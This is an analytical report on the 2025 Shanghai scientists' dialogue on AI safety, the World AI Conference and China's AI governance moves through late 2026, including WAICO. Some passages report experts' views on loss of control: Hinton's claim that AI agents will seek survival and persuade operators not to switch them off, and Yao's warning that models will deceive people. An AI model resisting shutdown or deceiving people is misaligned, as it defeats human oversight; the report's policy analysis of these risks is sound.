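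Signatories' public statements under their own names are better evidence of their views. Yao told Jin that AI safety is especially important because AI, unlike traditional algorithms, has no theoretical guarantees. He also noted that several experts expect people to struggle to control AI once it becomes smarter than they are. Hinton argued in his interview with Yicai that countries would cooperate on this problem because none of them wants AI to take over, and that any country that found a way to prevent it would gladly share the method. His argument gives a reason to think the agreement was sincere, but it covers only the goal of preventing a takeover. Countries could still disagree about how close the danger is and how much development to give up to avoid it.

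Research that takes sustained effort is stronger evidence of concern about AI safety than a signed statement. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the risk framework and model tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory released at the time of WAIC as a significant step for a country that had previously done little on risks such as strategic deception. It also judges Chinese evaluation work to be far less mature than American and British work. A year later, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that proposals built around loss of control were unlikely to gain traction, and that cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. If that is right, the loss-of-control risk that the scientists in Shanghai had agreed on was harder to turn into policy than misuse.

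## The World AI Conference and the diplomatic setting

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) opened in Shanghai on Saturday 26 July 2025, the morning after the dialogue ended. Concordia AI describes the yearly exhibition and policy conference as China's flagship AI event. According to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025), more than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries and regions came to the opening, and more than 800 companies took part in the exhibition.

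WAIC has become more political and more international. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, attended in both 2024 and 2025, and nobody of his rank had attended before. AI Frontiers describes earlier editions as almost exclusively domestic and notes that more foreign visitors came in 2025. Several scientists took part in both the closed dialogue and the public conference, which makes the two easy to confuse.

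### The week by date

| Date (2025) | Dialogue | Governments and WAIC |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Begins; Geoffrey Hinton arrives in Shanghai | |
| 23 July | Continues | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 24 July | Continues | Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, meets Hinton, Andrew Yao, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie |
| 25 July | Ends; scientists release the Shanghai Consensus | |
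| 26 July | | WAIC opens with Li's speech; China publishes its own action plan; WAIC holds a plenary on AI safety |
| 26–28 July | | Hinton meets Vice Minister Long Teng during the conference |

Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that Yao and other scientists released the Consensus on the evening of 25 July. Reporters had expected Hinton at the press conference, but he did not appear. The release date is further evidence against Jin's claim that the text dates from the conference itself. But Geopolitechs is not reliable on every date. It places the discussions "over the weekend", although the dialogue ended on the Friday, and dates the American plan to 24 July, perhaps because of the time difference.

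### Meetings with officials

IDAIS does not name the senior Chinese officials to whom the scientists presented their statement. The meeting with Chen might seem the obvious occasion, because he belongs to the Politburo, a group of 24 senior Communist Party officials, and met two of the leading participants during the dialogue.

Several details make this unlikely. Chen received his visitors on the morning of 24 July, more than a day before the scientists released the Consensus. IDAIS, however, says the presentation came after the technical discussions. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft, did not sign the statement. The official accounts of the meeting mention neither the dialogue nor any Chinese executives. Chen told the visitors that Shanghai was balancing development with safety, and they replied that both were equally important and required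 global cooperation.

Hinton's meeting with Long, a vice minister of science and technology, took place after the statement was complete, so its date fits better. But Concordia AI describes it as a meeting between Hinton and ministry officials, not a presentation by the group. Long said China attached great importance to both development and safety, and Hinton said AI must remain under human control. Neither official summary identifies the risks discussed, but Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with both officials, given how often he spoke about it in public that week.

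### What China announced at WAIC

In June 2025, a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) called the coming conference "an early litmus test" of how seriously China's leaders would engage with AI safety. In his speech, Li said that AI's risks had drawn widespread concern, that people should always control the technology, and that countries urgently needed to agree on how to balance development with security. But most of the speech was about sharing AI's benefits, especially with developing countries. The government published only a summary, and Concordia AI found its main messages very similar to those of his 2024 speech.

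Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. That afternoon, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu explained the proposal at a WAIC meeting of ministers and other representatives of more than 30 countries and international organisations. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) gave the organisation three aims: cooperation on innovation, help for developing countries, and coordination of rules and technical standards.

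The conference's main document was the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Most of the points concern development, including infrastructure, data, energy and industrial use. Point 10, on safety, proposes timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, different rules for different levels of risk, and arrangements for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. It also calls for ways to trace misuse and for more research on interpretability, meaning methods for understanding how a system reaches its outputs.

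Other points propose safety guidelines for open-source communities, as well as platforms through which countries could recognise one another's safety assessments. The platforms come closest to the international verification that the scientists wanted, since a government would need some reason to trust a test carried out abroad. But the plan contains no red lines, does not mention AI systems that deceive people or escape control, and includes "controllability" only as a general principle.

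The plan's legal weight is also uncertain. Concordia AI points out that China issued it under WAIC's name rather than the central government's, and that the plan names no agency to carry it out.

### Safety on the conference stage

Hinton was more explicit than Li. In his speech on 26 July, he argued that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, will seek to survive and gain more control because both help them achieve the goals people give them. He did not expect people to be able to switch off a system more intelligent than themselves, since it could persuade its operators not to. He compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who must make sure it will not kill them when it grows up.

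His remedy was an international network of AI safety institutes that would study how to train intelligent systems to be benevolent. Each country would work on its own systems and share what it learned. This would depend on the methods for making AI benevolent being largely separate from those for making it more intelligent. If they overlap, a country that shares its safety research also helps its rivals build more intelligent systems.

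Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory questioned a related part of the idea in a public conversation with Hinton later that day. He said that methods that keep a weaker system benevolent might fail for a stronger one, just as Newton's laws work for slow objects but fail near the speed of light. Hinton agreed that the methods would probably have to change as systems became more capable, and said this was a reason to start the research now.

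The exchange may also reveal something discussed at the closed dialogue. According to Geopolitechs' transcript, Zhou introduced the subject by recalling something Hinton had said "a few days ago". Both men had attended the dialogue that week, so Hinton may well have raised the idea there, although Zhou did not say where he had heard it.

Also on 26 July, CnAISDA, the network to which both Chinese hosts of the dialogue belong, held a three-hour plenary on development and safety. Concordia AI says it was the first main forum or plenary at WAIC to focus explicitly on AI safety. At the plenary, Huo Fupeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said that institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before. Yu Xiaohui, head of the ministry think tank CAICT, warned that people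 could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The plenary's most concrete result was a revised set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. Signatories now promised to take part in international dialogues on safety and to assess misuse in high-risk settings, but the new text did not define the "frontier" risks they were meant to prevent. Accounts differ on who signed. Concordia AI reports that five companies joined the original 17, while AI Frontiers writes that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was missing from the second round. AI Frontiers also says that none of the Chinese companies that signed similar international commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

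Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance among the conference's more than 100 smaller events, compared with 15 the year before.

### American and Chinese policy in July 2025

Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) describes the White House plan as a low-regulation strategy to secure American dominance. The plan emphasised American leadership in setting global standards, whereas China's plan treated the United Nations as the main channel for governance. In Shanghai, Li warned that technological monopolies and blockades would leave a few countries and companies in control of AI. He named no country, but the United States had spent several years tightening controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

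CADE's *China unveils Global AI Governance Action Plan two days after US strategy* treats the short gap between the plans as a sign of a growing global effort to shape AI governance. The two governments were rivals in that effort, but China's plan was probably not a reply to the American one. WAIC's dates had been public for weeks, and the plan had 13 points and, according to Ma, contributions from several countries, so it would have been hard to write in three days.

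The two governments had already diverged in February, when China and 57 other countries endorsed a declaration at the Paris AI summit and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. In March, Washington put the Beijing Academy of AI, a co-host of the 2024 dialogue, on the Entity List, which restricts American trade and technology transfers with listed organisations. AI Frontiers notes that the listing does not ban non-commercial contact but is likely to discourage it. The listing may have given SAIF, an American nonprofit, a reason to look for other Chinese partners in 2025, although Yao's role in the series was reason enough to choose his institute.

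### What the timing offered each side

The organisers do not appear to have explained why they held the dialogue in the same week as WAIC, so any explanation is inference. The simplest is travel. Hinton was 77, and people close to his schedule told Geopolitechs that this was his first long-haul international trip in years. He might not have travelled to Shanghai just for a closed meeting. Yao, Zhou, Stuart Russell and Gillian Hadfield attended the dialogue and also spoke at WAIC.

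The conference also brought officials and reporters to the city. A vice minister, the mayor and a Politburo member would have been much harder to reach in an ordinary week. Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and several universities also took advantage of this, holding a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination during the conference.

China gained prestige from the scientists' presence. More than two weeks before the opening, a Shanghai official announced that 12 winners of leading international awards would attend (Qian, 2025, *Top Scientists, Nobel Laureates to Gather in Shanghai for World AI Summit*). Hinton's call for cooperation also suited a government that was presenting itself as the more cooperative power. Yao saw an advantage for the city too, telling Jin that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance.

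The setting risked making the scientists' independent statement look like part of the host's diplomacy. The Consensus does not endorse WAICO or the Chinese action plan, but a reader who learned of all three in the same news report could easily assume that it did.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025), published two months earlier in May, came from a different kind of gathering, a scientific meeting under a government that was neither American nor Chinese. It built on the international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs and identified technical research areas that experts broadly considered valuable. The conference's organisers call it a living document and continue to invite comments.

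The Shanghai signatories went further than the Singapore text by asking for red lines and an international body to coordinate checks. The Singapore text was politically easier to endorse because governments can support a list of research priorities without accepting limits on their own developers. It also had a government's backing from the start, which the scientists in Shanghai still had to seek.

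### Did the scientists influence Chinese leaders?

Nothing announced at WAIC 2025 is evidence that the dialogue influenced official policy. Such evidence would be an official measure that followed the dialogue, matched something distinctive in its statement and had no more obvious cause. The scientists released their statement on Friday evening and the conference published the action plan the next day, so officials had almost certainly finished the plan before the statement came out.

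Concern about loss of control extended beyond the dialogue's participants. At the conference, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who has not signed any IDAIS statement, warned that AI systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond what people can predict and control. Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI in April. His remarks at the conference make it more likely that China's leaders had heard of the problem, but do not show what he told them in private.

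*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI, collects similar statements. It quotes Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and Zeng Yi's remarks to the UN Security Council on the risk of human extinction. But both men had signed IDAIS statements, so their views are weak evidence that the dialogues persuaded anyone new.

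The strongest evidence about the leadership's views came a year after the Shanghai dialogue, on 17 July 2026, when President Xi Jinping opened WAIC in person for the first time and referred to "loss of control" (*shikong*). Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists on Chinese technology policy, that this was his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. He had mentioned it in January at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. At WAIC, Xi also called for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response systems.

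The conference's closing document, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), addresses the same concerns. It calls for AI to remain "always" under human control, for guardrails on large language models, and for clear limits on what AI agents may decide. The 2025 action plan did not mention agents.

The DigiChina contributors disagree about what this change means. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift", because Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their speeches. She thinks the shift came partly from the progress of Chinese models, which made the risks seem less remote and gave Beijing a reason to show foreign audiences that it shared their concerns. She leaves open whether the motive is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects practical effects,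 including more testing before release and stricter rules on which models companies may publish.

Arcesati is more doubtful that Xi meant what AI safety researchers mean. In Chinese policy, "controllability" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, used a broad notion of human control that included preserving people's judgement and power. A leader could want all of this without believing that an AI system might deceive its developers. Arcesati suggests watching whether technical safety research accelerates or the government simply regulates the industry more tightly.

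AI Frontiers had raised a similar doubt in 2025, arguing that frontier safety came second to economic growth in both China's domestic policy and its diplomacy. It noted that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget, and described the network as a platform for engaging with foreigners, not yet equipped to do significant research or testing of its own.

Even if Xi's concern was sincere, its source is unclear. None of these accounts traces his words to the dialogue, and Lu's explanation does not depend on it. Chinese leaders could have heard the same warnings from Zheng, from Yao in other settings or from several other unofficial dialogues. The Shanghai meeting may have contributed, but its influence cannot be separated from theirs.

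### The cooperation organisation by late 2026

WAICO is the clearest outcome of WAIC 2025, and it moved quickly from proposal to treaty. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

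By November there were 38 founding members. China became the first to ratify the agreement that month, Cao and Sun (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. They quoted a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that China was still working to get the organisation running and would concentrate on practical cooperation with developing countries.

WAICO differs from the body the scientists had requested to help verify red lines. Another Xinhua report, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), lists WAICO's priorities as training and technical help, matching countries' needs with suppliers, and support for the UN's role in governance. It also tells prospective members that joining will not place unnecessary constraints on their AI development, whereas an organisation that verified red lines would have to constrain at least some developers.

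Membership is a further obstacle, since these reports do not name the United States among the signatories, and a body without it could not verify the behaviour of the leading American developers. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, quote George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Schaefer likewise regards WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance, and wrote in July that she would want to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that it was gaining real traction.

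Washington and Beijing agreed to hold their own talks on AI after President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The red lines would most affect developers in these two countries, so the talks offer a more direct route to adopting the scientists' proposals than WAICO does. In July, Lu described the talks as still taking shape.
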